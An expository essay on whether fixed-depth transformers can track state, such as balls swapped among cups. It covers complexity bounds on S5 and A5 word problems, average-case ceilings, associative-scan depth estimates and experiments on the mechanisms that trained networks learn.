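The bound would be less informative if fixed-depth transformers also failed on many easier problems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that, for an idealised transformer with log precision and a fixed number of layers, the boundary between what it can and cannot do lies exactly at solvability. In this idealisation, each attention head averages equally over the positions with the highest score, instead of spreading weight over all positions by a smooth formula.

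The result concerns regular languages, the sets of sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise. The ways that input sequences can change a machine's state form a monoid, which is solvable if every group inside it is solvable. Assuming that TC0 differs from NC1, the idealised transformer recognises a regular language if and only if the language's monoid is solvable.

The proof that solvable structure is enough uses Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that every finite monoid can be built as a cascade of simple components. In a cascade, how each component processes the input depends on the current state of the components before it. The triangular card was an example, since the count of turns depended on whether the card was face up. A solvable monoid needs only two kinds of component.

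A flip-flop stores the last value written to it, like a variable in a program. One attention layer can implement it by giving high scores to the positions where a value was written, with a small bonus for later positions, so that it retrieves the most recent value.

The construction uses eight layers for a counter, which adds numbers modulo a prime p. Attention heads first count how often each number from 0 to p − 1 has occurred so far. Further layers reduce these counts modulo p. The feed-forward network then multiplies each count by the number it counts, adds the results and reduces the sum modulo p.

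Stacking these blocks gives a network for the whole cascade, with one layer per flip-flop and eight per counter. The card needs one counter modulo 2 and one modulo 3, so 16 layers are enough to track it through a sequence of any length. Four balls in four cups need three counters modulo 2 and one modulo 3, or 32 layers. With five balls, no fixed number of layers is enough for every length, unless the conjecture is false.

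The other direction of the result follows the argument for S5: if the monoid contains a non-solvable group, Barrington's method works inside that group, so the problem is complete for NC1 and lies outside TC0 under the conjecture. This upper limit also applies to ordinary softmax attention with log precision, but whether softmax attention can achieve everything below the limit is still open. The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

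### Lower bounds without a conjecture

A bound that did not assume TC0 and NC1 are different would be better, but for S5 with log precision there is reason to expect that proving one will be difficult. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that reads the description of a threshold circuit and an input, then evaluates the circuit on that input, using 2d layers for a circuit of depth d. If constant-depth threshold circuits for S5 existed, perhaps a different one for every length, one fixed-depth transformer could follow the balls at all lengths when given the right circuit description before the story. A proof that transformers cannot do this even with such a prompt would therefore separate TC0 from NC1.

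Their construction lets tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which the decoders behind current language models do not allow. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) uses this restriction to prove the first unconditional lower bound for decoders with any constant number of layers. The task is to compose L functions, which the prompt lists as tables. The network must look up a value in the first table, use the result to look up a value in the second, and so on. The paper proves that a decoder with L layers cannot do this for long prompts unless its width grows as a power of the prompt length, while L + 1 layers can do it with a much smaller network.

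The proof models the network as a game in which players sit in a line, each holding part of the prompt. In each round, which represents a layer, a player may question those who hold earlier parts and receive short answers. The length of the answers depends on H × d × p, where H is the number of heads, d the dimension of each head and p the number of bits per number. The bound applies when this product is at most n^(1/16) for one layer and n^(1/256) for two, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. For two layers and a million tokens, the limit is about 1.06, which every real network exceeds, so this result too is about how the required network size grows with prompt length.

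More importantly here, the result does not cover the swap story. Chen and colleagues compose a fixed number of functions whose tables grow with the prompt, whereas the swap story composes a growing number of functions on only five objects. An earlier bound for a single layer also depends on large tables. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that one layer cannot compose two functions on a set of n objects if H(d + 1)p is less than n log n, roughly the number of bits in a function's table. For n = 5, n log n is less than 12 bits, so the bound rules out only layers too small to be of interest.

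Arguments of this kind count the information that has to pass between parts of the network, and composing permutations of five objects requires very little. A block of swaps of any length has the same effect as one of 120 permutations, which can be encoded in seven bits. In the game of Chen and colleagues, players may compute as much as they like between messages, so each could work out the effect of its own block and send those seven bits to the last player, who would know the final arrangement after one round. The difficulty for a transformer is computing the effect of each block, and only the circuit argument, which relies on a conjecture, applies to that difficulty.

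## What the bound takes from the prediction argument

A model that perfectly predicted swap stories of every length would solve the S5 word problem, because asking it about each of the five balls would give the whole arrangement. This takes five forward passes, but He and colleagues prove that any fixed number of passes through a fixed-depth transformer still amounts to a constant-depth circuit. If TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can perfectly predict swap stories of every length.

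The argument works even if the predictor is imperfect. If a model's loss on the last token is below 1 bit for every story, it always gives the right cup a probability above 1/2, so its most probable cup is always the right one. Under the conjecture, every fixed-depth transformer therefore has stories on which its loss on the last token is at least 1 bit.

Merrill and colleagues extend the point beyond balls and cups, concluding that neither transformers nor common state-space models, a related architecture, can in general follow chess games, evaluate code or track the characters in a long narrative. For chess, they translate each permutation into a fixed series of moves that rearranges five pieces, a rook and four queens, so the product of the permutations can be read from the final board. The result applies to notation that gives only the starting and target squares of each move. Standard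 notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives examples in code where predicting the next token requires tracking a state through n lines, and suggests that variants "could conceivably manifest as subproblems of next-token prediction" in natural language. If the critics are right, no fixed-depth transformer can be the accurate predictor in Sutskever's argument.

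### What the two sides share

According to the prediction argument, if a network predicts accurately, its computation distinguishes between histories that lead to different states. Supporters point to how well language models predict and conclude that the models make these distinctions. The critics use much the same conditional to show that an accurate predictor would have solved the word problem. Since no fixed-depth transformer can solve that problem at every length, they conclude that none predicts accurately at every length.

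So the bound refutes the assumption that a fixed-depth transformer meets the condition for swap stories of every length, but it does not refute the conditional itself. It also does not show that such a transformer fails to distinguish between states. A network that gets some long stories wrong may still get every short one right, and its outputs on the short ones then depend on where the balls are.

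Supporters mainly lose the ability to extrapolate from short stories to longer ones. Suppose a network's measured loss is close to zero on stories of up to 50 swaps. The conditional applies to those stories. A recurrent network that updates its arrangement at every swap could have learned how swaps work and also manage stories of 5,000 or 50,000. For a fixed-depth transformer, extrapolating this way must fail at some length if the conjecture holds.

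### From the worst case to the average

One objection to the critics' case is that training minimises average loss, while the theorem concerns worst cases. Under the theorem, a network fails at 1,000 swaps if it gets a single story of that length wrong. Its average loss could still be indistinguishable from zero, so it would be odd to call its tracking an illusion.

For random sequences of permutations, a trick that Miles and Viola (2014), in *Shielding circuits with groups*, credit to a 1988 work by Kilian meets this objection. It turns any sequence into a random one without losing track of the product. He and colleagues use the following version. Let x(1), x(2), …, x(n) be any sequence of permutations. Draw n + 1 further permutations r(0), r(1), …, r(n) independently and uniformly at random, and replace each x(i) by r(i−1)⁻¹ x(i) r(i). In the product of the new sequence, every r from r(1)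 to r(n−1) stands next to its own inverse and cancels:

r(0)⁻¹ x(1) r(1) · r(1)⁻¹ x(2) r(2) · … · r(n−1)⁻¹ x(n) r(n) = r(0)⁻¹ · x(1) x(2) … x(n) · r(n)

Multiplying the result by r(0) on the left and by r(n)⁻¹ on the right gives the original product.

For example, the swap of cups 1 and 3 (32145) followed by the swap of cups 3 and 5 (12543) has the product 52143. If the random draws are r(0) = 23451, r(1) = 21345 and r(2) = 14325, the two swaps become 53124 and 41523, whose product is 35412. Multiplying 23451 by 35412 and then by the inverse of 14325, which is 14325 itself, gives 52143 again.

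The new sequence is uniformly random whatever the original was, because each element contains a fresh random factor r(i), and multiplying a fixed permutation by a uniformly random one gives a uniformly random permutation. Even a sequence chosen because the network gets it wrong becomes a typical random sequence.

Suppose that a transformer gives the right product for 90% of random sequences. To find the product of a particular sequence, one can disguise it 101 times with fresh random draws, run the transformer on all the copies, undo each disguise and take the most common answer. The answers are independent and each is right with probability 0.9, so the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a trillion. The procedure also needs little depth, because small lookup tables apply and remove the disguises, the copies run in parallel, and majority gates count the votes.

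If the number of copies grows in proportion to n, the chance of error becomes so small that a single fixed set of random draws works for all sequences of length n at once. With those draws built in, the circuit solves the word problem on every input. The non-uniform version of the conjecture, which covers circuits with built-in values, implies that this is impossible, so under that conjecture a fixed-depth transformer cannot be right on 90% of random sequences at every length.

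A majority vote works only if the network is right more than half the time. He and colleagues lower the threshold for A5 almost to chance by also using the pattern of the network's errors. After the disguise is removed, each answer is the true product multiplied by some error, and the disguise makes the distribution of errors the same for every original sequence. A circuit can therefore store this distribution as a table of 60 entries, one for each possible error. It tries each of the 60 permutations as the true product and chooses the one for which the observed answers best match the table.

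This method can fail only if the table is almost unchanged when every error is multiplied by some permutation u other than the identity. The random factor r(0) also renumbers the cups in each error, so errors that differ only by an even renumbering are equally common. If the table is nearly unchanged by u, it must therefore be nearly unchanged by every such renumbering of u. In A5, these renumbered versions generate the whole group, so all 60 entries must be nearly equal. The entry for no error is the network's accuracy, so the method can fail only if that accuracy is close to 1/60. Any network whose accuracy stays at least 1/n^k above 1/60, for some fixed k, would give a constant-depth solution to the whole problem.

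S5 allows slightly more. The renumbered versions of an even permutation generate only the even permutations, so the table may contain 1/60 for every even error and zero for every odd one. A network that computes the parity of the product correctly and guesses the rest produces this table.

### What a shallow circuit can find out about the product

Miles and Viola had already proved the key result for A5 in a paper on cryptography. They wanted to protect the secrets inside a circuit from an attacker who can observe its wires but can compute only limited functions of the values on them. In their scheme, a sequence of permutations stands for 0 if its product is the identity and for 1 if its product is another fixed permutation. The scheme is secure if the attacker cannot tell sequences that stand for 0 from sequences that stand for 1.

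They say a group fools a class of circuits if, for every element g, the circuits produce almost the same distribution of outputs on random sequences with product g as on unrestricted random sequences. They prove that if TC0 differs from NC1, A5 fools constant-depth circuits with majority gates. More precisely, for every k there are infinitely many lengths n at which the two distributions differ by at most 1/n^k for every such circuit with size at most n^k and at most k log n output bits.

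The proof combines Kilian's trick with Barrington's theorem. Suppose a shallow circuit could distinguish two products with even a small advantage. For any yes-or-no problem in NC1, Barrington's program translates the input into a sequence with one product for "yes" and the other for "no". Omitting r(0) and r(n) from the disguise leaves the product unchanged, so the disguise can generate as many independent random sequences with that product as needed. Running the shallow circuit on all of them and counting its outputs would then give the answer, which would put every problem in NC1 in TC0.

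The theorem applies to the vectors inside a transformer as well as to its final prediction, because under log precision the vector at any one position has at most c log2 n bits. At the lengths the theorem covers, no single vector in any layer carries more than a negligible amount of information about the product of a random A5 sequence, so a more powerful decoder would not help. A decoder could recover the product only by reading the vectors at many positions and composing the permutations itself.

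A related result would hold even if TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal. Miles (2013), in *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC^1*, lets the number of objects grow with the number of permutations. He shows that even NC1 circuits then cannot distinguish between the products, assuming that NC1 differs from L, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Since NC1 contains TC0, the result also applies to fixed-depth transformers. The average-case bound can therefore rest on this assumption instead for stories whose cast grows with their length.

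### Ceilings

He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best average accuracy that any circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. They introduced it to predict how much accuracy models lose when their chains of thought are erased. The ceiling depends on both the question and how likely each input is. It makes sense only for growing inputs, since at any single length a large enough circuit can store all the answers. One therefore fixes the depth and the exponent that limits the size, and examines the best accuracy as the input length n grows.

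The ceilings below are for four word problems on random sequences. The accuracies come from He et al., who omit terms that vanish as n grows, and the losses follow by arithmetic.

| Word problem | Elements | Accuracy by chance | Ceiling | Loss by chance (bits) | Lowest loss at the ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 5.91 | 0 |
| Even permutations of four objects, with a counter modulo 5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 5.91 | 0 |
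| S5 | 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| A5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 5.91 | 5.91 |

The first two groups are solvable, so a shallow circuit can compute the product of any sequence, although small models trained without chains of thought do not always find the solution. For A5, a shallow circuit can do no better than guessing. For S5, it can do twice as well as chance, because it can find the parity of the product by counting the odd permutations in the sequence, and this rules out half of the 120 possible answers.

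An upper limit on accuracy implies a lower limit on average loss, which training minimises. If a network answers by sampling from its own probabilities, its accuracy is the average probability it assigns to the right answer, so this average cannot exceed the accuracy limit. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its average is never less than the negative logarithm of the average probability. With an accuracy limit of 1/60, the average loss is therefore at least log2 60 ≈ 5.91 bits, regardless of training time or data.

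When a text reveals the position of every ball after a long random sequence from S5, a model with no information about the state has an average loss of 6.91 bits, as calculated earlier. The loss is 5.91 bits for a model with only the parity and zero for a model with the full state (all three figures are arithmetic). Parity does not help predict the first three balls. Two balls and two cups then remain, and parity determines which ball goes where, so the loss on the fourth ball is zero instead of 1 bit. If the text mentions only ball A, parity does not help, and the loss stays at 2.32 bits.

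In these tasks each event is a uniformly random permutation, while each event in a swap story exchanges only two balls. Long stories of random swaps are still no easier than these tasks. After an even number of random swaps, their combined effect is close to a uniformly random even permutation, and the deviation roughly halves with each further swap. One can therefore replace each element of a random A5 sequence with a random block of swaps that has the same effect. If the block length grows with log n, the result is almost indistinguishable from an ordinary random swap story. A transformer that beat 1/60 on such stories by a fixed margin would then also do so on A5. So the objection about average loss fails for long enough random swap stories.

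### How far the critics' case reaches

The qualification "long enough" matters because the ceilings describe what happens as n grows for a fixed depth and a fixed limit on size, and the theory doesn't give the length at which a particular network falls to its ceiling. Since 1,000 swaps take only ten rounds of merging, a network with 100 layers may have more than enough depth for them. The standard conjecture also guarantees the bound only at infinitely many lengths, so He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger version to obtain it at all sufficiently large lengths. These results don't rule out a current model that follows five balls perfectly through every story it is likely to receive.

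The results also assume uniformly random events, and a different distribution can remove the difficulty almost entirely. He et al. consider sequences from A5 in which, with probability at least 1 − 2^−n, at most three elements differ from the identity. A shallow circuit can find those elements by counting and then multiply them with a lookup table. The ceiling is therefore at least 1 − 2^−n, although solving every possible input is as hard as before. The same method works for any fixed number of events that change something, so a long story is easy in this sense if only a few of its events move anything.

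How much composition ordinary text requires is an empirical question, because it is not a uniformly random sequence of permutations. Some of the critics' examples are unusual, such as a chess game with four black queens lined up next to a rook. Merrill and colleagues also add "at least in the worst case" to their claim that state-space models cannot express solutions to such problems.

If long random swap stories are rare, failing at them hardly affects a model's overall loss. Suppose one document in a million contains such a story with a full reveal, and each document has 1,000 tokens. A loss of 5.91 bits per reveal then adds about six billionths of a bit per token to the average. A transformer could predict its training text almost as well as possible and still perform at chance on these stories. Supporters of the prediction argument therefore cannot infer from a low overall loss that a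 model tracks such states, and critics cannot treat failure on these stories as evidence that it predicts ordinary text badly.

The theorem of Merrill and colleagues supports the claim that a fixed-depth transformer cannot track every state at every length. The word "illusion" in their title suggests a stronger claim, that it tracks no state, which the theorem does not support. In the idealised model of the previous section, a fixed-depth transformer can in principle track a light switch, the triangular card or four balls in four cups through a story of any length. With enough layers, it can track five balls up to any length chosen in advance. Even when a random story is too long for it, it can still compute the parity of the arrangement, which is one fact about the state. The stronger claim is close to true only for long random sequences from a group such as A5, where the parity is always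 even and a shallow network can learn essentially nothing else about the product.

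## How far a single pass can track state at bounded lengths

Every language model has a limit on how much text it can read at once. Supporters of the prediction argument can therefore accept the bound and reply that it only matters for inputs longer than any model will ever process. The strength of this reply depends on how long a sequence a realistic number of layers can track. The reply would be weak if each swap needed its own layer, but combining swaps in blocks lets the same number of layers track far longer sequences.

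### Eight swaps in three rounds

An associative scan computes a long product by combining neighbouring blocks in rounds. Suppose the story of the five balls continues with four more swaps: cups 2 and 5, cups 3 and 4, cups 1 and 5, and cups 2 and 3. The scan multiplies the eight swaps in pairs, then multiplies the four results in pairs, then multiplies the remaining two.

| Round | Swaps 1 and 2 | Swaps 3 and 4 | Swaps 5 and 6 | Swaps 7 and 8 |
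|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 32145, 12543 | 14325, 21345 | 15342, 12435 | 52341, 13245 |
| 1 | 52143 | 24315 | 15432 | 53241 |
| 2 | 54213 (swaps 1 to 4) | | 51423 (swaps 5 to 8) | |
| 3 | 32154 (swaps 1 to 8) | | | |

In round 2, for example, 52143 leaves the ball in cup 2 where it is and 24315 then moves it to cup 4, so the second digit of their product is 4. The final product, 32154, turns ABCDE into CBAED, the same arrangement as doing the eight swaps one at a time. Both methods take seven multiplications. In the step-by-step method, each multiplication after the first needs the result of the one before, while the scan does four at once, then two, then one. The scan can do this because the product is the same however the multiplications are bracketed.

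A model that has to give the arrangement after every swap needs more than the single tree in the table. In the version Li and colleagues describe, each position keeps a block of swaps that ends at its own swap, and each round joins that block to the one that ends just before it starts. At the seventh swap, the block covers swaps 6 and 7 after one round, swaps 4 to 7 after two, and swaps 1 to 7 after three. All eight positions finish within three rounds.

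Each further round doubles the length, so 20 rounds are enough for a million swaps.

### How many layers a round costs

A transformer may need more than one layer for each round of the scan. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine on inputs of length n if its depth grows in proportion to log n. Their construction needed an unusual architecture and different weights for every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both requirements. For every regular language, they construct one transformer with a block of eight layers that runs ⌈log2 n⌉ times (log2 n rounded up), followed by nine more layers. It recognises the language at every input length with the same weights.

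The swap stories that leave the balls in a given arrangement form a regular language, so the theorem covers S5. The theorem does not require solvability, which mattered only when the depth had to stay constant. The proof idealises attention in the same way as the earlier result on solvable monoids.

Much of the depth goes to computing which positions should combine their blocks in each round. Merrill and Sabharwal build a seven-layer routine for dividing small whole numbers to help with this. If each round can have its own weights, those weights can encode the round number, and 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. The table applies both formulas.

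| Events | Layers, one per event | Rounds of a scan | Layers with a repeated block | Layers with separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 89 | 45 |
| 64,000 | 64,000 | 16 | 137 | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 169 | 85 |

Read in the other direction, the formula for separate weights gives the length that a network of fixed depth can cover. With 32 layers, it covers 64 events. With 80 layers, the depth of the 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B, it covers about 262,000. (The introduction to the paper gives 107 and 440,000, which one gets by not rounding log2 n up.)

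Extra width is a poor substitute for these layers because, under the usual conjecture, a network of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any power of n. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that a related task, following entities through n changes of state, requires log n + 1 layers.

A language model cannot use all its layers for a scan, because it also has to turn each sentence into a permutation and do the rest of the work of prediction. But a swap takes several tokens to describe, so a text of a million tokens contains far fewer than a million swaps. The reply seems right that suitable weights exist for nearly any text a deep model could read, though training may not find them.

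### What trained networks reach

Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to predict the running product at every position in sequences of up to 1,024 permutations from the group A5, using 100 million sequences. For each depth, they took the best run and recorded the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate. The results lie close to the line d = 4.8 log2 n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the length tracked. By this fit, 6 layers can track about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310, and doubling the length requires about five more layers.

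The slope is close to the four layers per doubling in the construction with separate weights. But that construction covers only 16 events with 24 layers, and the trained networks do much better. The construction gives an upper limit on the depth required, and that limit is apparently loose.

In a second series, the networks all had six layers, and their widths ranged from 128 to 1,024. Each doubling of the width let the network track only about seven more events. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about 2^145 to track 1,000 events.

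He and colleagues ran a similar experiment with smaller networks that had no chain of thought. These had two, four or eight layers and were also trained to output the running product at every position. They measured the tracked prefix, which is the longest opening stretch of a sequence with at least 90% accuracy at every position. With two layers, the prefix stayed at about 8 events however long the input was. It levelled off at about 30 with four layers and reached about 110 with eight. The last figure is less certain because the comparison stops at inputs of 128 events. At 256, the fixed training budget was too small for the networks to learn even commutative groups.

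Accuracy on the final product followed the same pattern. It collapsed at 16 events for the two-layer networks and at 64 events for the four-layer networks, while the eight-layer networks were still right 88.6% of the time at 64 events.

If each layer merged blocks in pairs, two layers would cover 4 events and four layers would cover 16. The smaller networks covered more than that, so they must have combined more than two blocks in some layers, which attention allows because a position can read from several others at once. Pairwise merging over eight layers would cover 256 events, and the eight-layer networks covered fewer.

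The two experiments give different constants. The line from Merrill and Sabharwal predicts about 31 events at eight layers, while He and colleagues measured 110. The experiments used different accuracy thresholds, sequence lengths and training schedules, any of which could contribute to the gap. In both, adding layers extended the range considerably, but neither supports a precise forecast for a large language model.

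### Two mechanisms that transformers learn

Accuracy doesn't show whether a network uses a scan, so Li and colleagues looked for signs of one inside trained networks. They generated a million distinct sequences of 100 permutations for each of S3 and S5, used 90% of them for training, and kept the rest for analysis. The models had to give the state after every permutation. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers, pretrained on ordinary text. Others used GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, with and without pretraining.

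One method was a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the state, or only its parity, from the vector at one position in one layer. If a network uses a scan, the share of positions where the probe finds the correct state should roughly double with each layer, because the blocks that reach back to the start double in length. If the network simulates the updates step by step, the share should grow by the same amount with each layer.

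A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also used prefix patching. They ran a network on a sequence and then on a copy with a different first permutation, chosen so that the final state differed. They ran the copy again, replacing one layer's vectors at the first t positions with those from the original run. If the prediction changed to the original answer, the vectors at those positions must have carried the difference.

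In the eight-swap example, the information about swap 1 that the final answer will use starts at position 1. A scan moves it to position 2 after one round, position 4 after two, and position 8 after three. Under this test, overwriting the first three positions after the second round should therefore leave the final answer unchanged, while overwriting the first four should restore the original answer. The number of positions that must be overwritten to restore it doubles with every round, whereas in step-by-step simulation it would grow by one per layer.

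Two patterns appeared across the models, in both permutation groups. In some models, the patching and probing results both matched the scan. The others computed the parity of the state first and then used something like a scan for the rest. In these parity-first models, a probe could read the parity from fairly early layers, well before the full state. Patching gave the doubling pattern when the original and the copy had final states of the same parity. When the parities differed, patching showed that the network had computed the parity for the whole sequence at about the same depth, around layers 3 to 5.

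The attention heads fit this account, since finding the parity means counting the odd permutations. In a parity-first model trained on S5, two heads attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at over 80% of the sequence lengths tested. In the scan-only S5 model, no head did so at more than 6%. Li and colleagues caution that each pattern is necessary for its mechanism but doesn't prove it. They suspect that the parity-first models compute the rest of the state partly by memorisation.

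On S3, the models could have used a better solution, since two rounds of counting are enough to track the triangular card at any length. Li and colleagues looked for a mechanism of this kind and found no evidence of it in any model.

The scan-only and parity-first models were both almost perfect up to a length close to the 100 permutations they had trained on, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The scan-only models generally stayed accurate to longer lengths than the parity-first models, and they began to fail on parity and the full state at the same length. The parity-first models began to fail on the full state at a shorter length than on parity. In a further experiment, five GPT-2 models trained on S3 sequences of 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and 100. All five were perfect at 25. The two that had learned a scan generalized to 50 without training on that length, but the three parity-first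 models did not.

The mechanism a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and hardly on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn the scan if they had already been trained on text and the parity-first method if they had not. Changing only the order of the training data could also change the outcome. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome by training a model on another task first. Training it to predict parity led to the parity-first method, and training it to predict the next token in documents with a simple topic structure led to the scan. Random documents had no effect. This suggests that learning to predict the next token can prepare a network for state tracking even when the training text involves no tracking, though they tested this only on artificial documents made of S3 elements.

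### Whether training finds a solution that exists

Critics can object, with some justification, that all this shows only what transformers can do under favourable training. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers with up to 16 layers learned to simulate all 19 finite-state machines they tried, including A5 and S5, with over 99% accuracy on sequences of 100 events. These were the best of 20 runs, and training was highly unstable. The networks also reached 99.6% on S5 when the target was only the position of one object. But when training revealed the state at only a small fraction of positions in the sequence, transformers could fail to learn S5, while a recurrent network still succeeded.

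More recent experiments confirm that learning depends heavily on these intermediate answers. When He and colleagues gave their small networks only the final product as a target, accuracy stayed at chance on every group, even for adding eight numbers modulo 60. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 200,000 training runs to search for the smallest training set from which a network could learn a task. With only the final total as a target, six-layer transformers learned modular addition only in the easiest settings. Single-layer recurrent networks learned it for longer sequences and larger moduli, and from far fewer examples.

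Training a model can take a lot of data even with a target at every step. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a transformer needed about 2 million training sequences if it had to give each running total as soon as it read the number, but 1,700 were enough if it could write out the totals one after another afterwards.

This matters for the prediction argument because ordinary text rarely gives the whole state after each event. In Sutskever's detective novel, the culprit's name is revealed once, near the end. A swap story that reveals one ball after 100 swaps is more like the training that failed than the training that worked. Language models are also trained on short and easy cases, which may help them, and the text-trained Pythia models of Li and colleagues tended towards the better mechanism. But I would not infer that ordinary training finds suitable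 weights just because they exist.

Training sometimes misses a solution that would work at every length. This happened with the solvable group that combines the even permutations of four objects with a counter modulo 5. At 128 events, He and colleagues' four-layer networks got the product right only a quarter of the time. The networks had learned to sort the 60 possible products almost perfectly into 15 classes of four by counting, but they guessed within each class.

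Large models can also fail at lengths far inside the range that their depth allows. In a test by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models from 2025 with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to track an object's orientation through a series of rotations, which is the A5 problem put into words. The prompt listed the result of each rotation from each of the 60 orientations. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3% at any length from 4 to 16 rotations, against 1.7% by chance. Four rotations take only four successive lookups, so a shortage of layers is an unlikely explanation. The models did equally badly on addition modulo 60, which no depth bound rules out.

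### Solutions that stop at the training length

A network may also learn a rule that works at the lengths it was trained on but fails at longer ones. Liu and colleagues found this with the light switch, which a single layer can solve by counting the flips with attention and then using the feed-forward network to decide whether the count is odd. Their networks were accurate when about half the events were flips, but less accurate when the number of flips was one that rarely appeared in training. The networks had apparently learned case by case which counts are odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences.

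One layer is enough to track the light switch, so depth cannot explain this failure. The two-layer networks of He and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 128 events and still tracked only about eight, so short training sequences cannot explain their failure. A model that loses track of the balls after 100 swaps could have too few layers or could have trained on sequences that were too short, and the theorem covers only the first case.

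The weakness persists in recent work. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training a transformer on one sequence length did little for its performance on other lengths, and sometimes harmed it, as if it were learning a separate solution for each. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an ordinary transformer tested on 256 swaps, beyond its training length, gave the right final arrangement 0.85% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that making fixed-depth transformers larger did not extend the lengths they could handle as recurrent computation did, though the recurrent models also fell towards chance on much longer sequences.

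Some transformers, however, do succeed beyond the training length. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), two-layer transformers learned to sort in either one stage or two. The two-stage networks succeeded on longer lists while the one-stage networks failed, and the starting weights influenced which method a network learned. A network can therefore be accurate at the training lengths whether or not its method works on longer inputs.

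### What success within a range shows

A network that tracks the balls correctly for 100 events but fails on longer sequences has still learned something about their arrangement. It cannot have memorized the answers, because there are about 10^208 sequences of 100 permutations from S5, and Li and colleagues trained their networks on 900,000 of them. To be right on new sequences, a network has to compute something that varies with the product of the permutations, and the premises of the prediction argument require only that.

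A network's information about the state can also be partial. A parity-first model that has lost the full state but still gets the parity right has one bit of real information about the arrangement, even if its method is a heuristic.

The output of such a network may still depend on the history behind a state, which should no longer matter once the state is known. The prediction argument requires a network to separate histories that lead to different states, but not to treat histories alike when they lead to the same state. A light that is off at the start is off after 50 flips and after 90, but a network that has learned the parity of common counts may get the first right and the second wrong.

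A network that solves each length separately has the same defect. A story of 40 swaps and one of 90 can end with the same arrangement of balls in cups, and the network may reach the two answers by computations that have little in common. Its accuracy is good evidence that it can distinguish the arrangements at those lengths, but weak evidence that it has a single representation of the arrangement that it could reuse in a longer story. A more direct test would be to add the same few swaps to both stories and check whether the network's predictions still agree, including when this makes the longer story exceed the training length.

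## How much composition ordinary text and code demand

A random story of 100 swaps is an unusual text. In novels, news reports and most programs, only a few facts change at a time, and the ones that matter are often repeated. Supporters of the prediction argument can therefore accept that a fixed-depth transformer fails on long compositions, and reply that ordinary text seldom requires them. Theorists can say quite precisely which kinds of update require composition, but it is much less clear how often those kinds occur in text.

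### Four levels of update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts updates into four levels by what one must know to work out the new value. The example sentences below describe guests in a hotel whose rooms form a ring. The last two columns show whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers can track such updates at every length, with either ordinary attention and constant precision or the solvability theorem's idealised attention and log precision.

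| Level | Code | Narrative | Constant precision | Log precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | Ana was born in Leeds. | yes | yes |
| Overwrite by value | `x = 2` | Ana moved to room 2. | in part, depending on rounding | yes |
| Change by self-reference | `x = x + 5` | Ana moved five rooms clockwise. | no | yes |
| Swap by reference | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Ana and Ben swapped rooms. | no | up to four objects; five or more only if TC0 equals NC1 |

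To answer a question about a write-once fact, a network only has to find the sentence that states it. With overwriting by value, it has to find the latest sentence, which contains the whole answer. For example, "Ana moved to room 2" establishes where Ana is, whatever she did before. Changes by self-reference accumulate, so all of them matter, although counting is enough when they are moves around a ring. A swap by reference gives Ana whatever room Ben had. If the text last mentioned Ben's room several swaps ago, the network also has to work out Ben's room before the swap, which may depend on someone else's room.

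The level of composition a sentence demands depends on its wording as well as on the event it describes. If Bob is in the lounge, "Taylor moves to Bob's current location" and "Taylor moves to the lounge" describe the same move, but the first is an update by reference and the second is an update by value. A writer who wants readers to follow the story will probably name the lounge.

Real transformers may struggle even with the easier levels. The paper also considers transformers whose precision is constant except in the sums inside attention. These can track only some of the worlds in which new values overwrite old ones, yet theorists think the tasks these transformers can express are the ones on which trained transformers generalise to longer inputs. As evidence on self-reference, Strobl and colleagues report a 2020 experiment in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to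 50 symbols.

### How a restated fact shortens the computation

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eve start in rooms 1 to 5. They swap rooms six times, and after the fourth swap the narrator mentions that Eve opened the door of room 1 to a waiter.

| Event | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve |
| Ana and Ben swap | Ben | Ana | Cleo | Dev | Eve |
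| Ben and Cleo swap | Cleo | Ana | Ben | Dev | Eve |
| Cleo and Dev swap | Dev | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Eve |
| Dev and Eve swap | Eve | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
| Eve opens the door of room 1 | Eve | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
| Eve and Cleo swap | Cleo | Ana | Ben | Eve | Dev |
| Cleo and Ana swap | Ana | Cleo | Ben | Eve | Dev |

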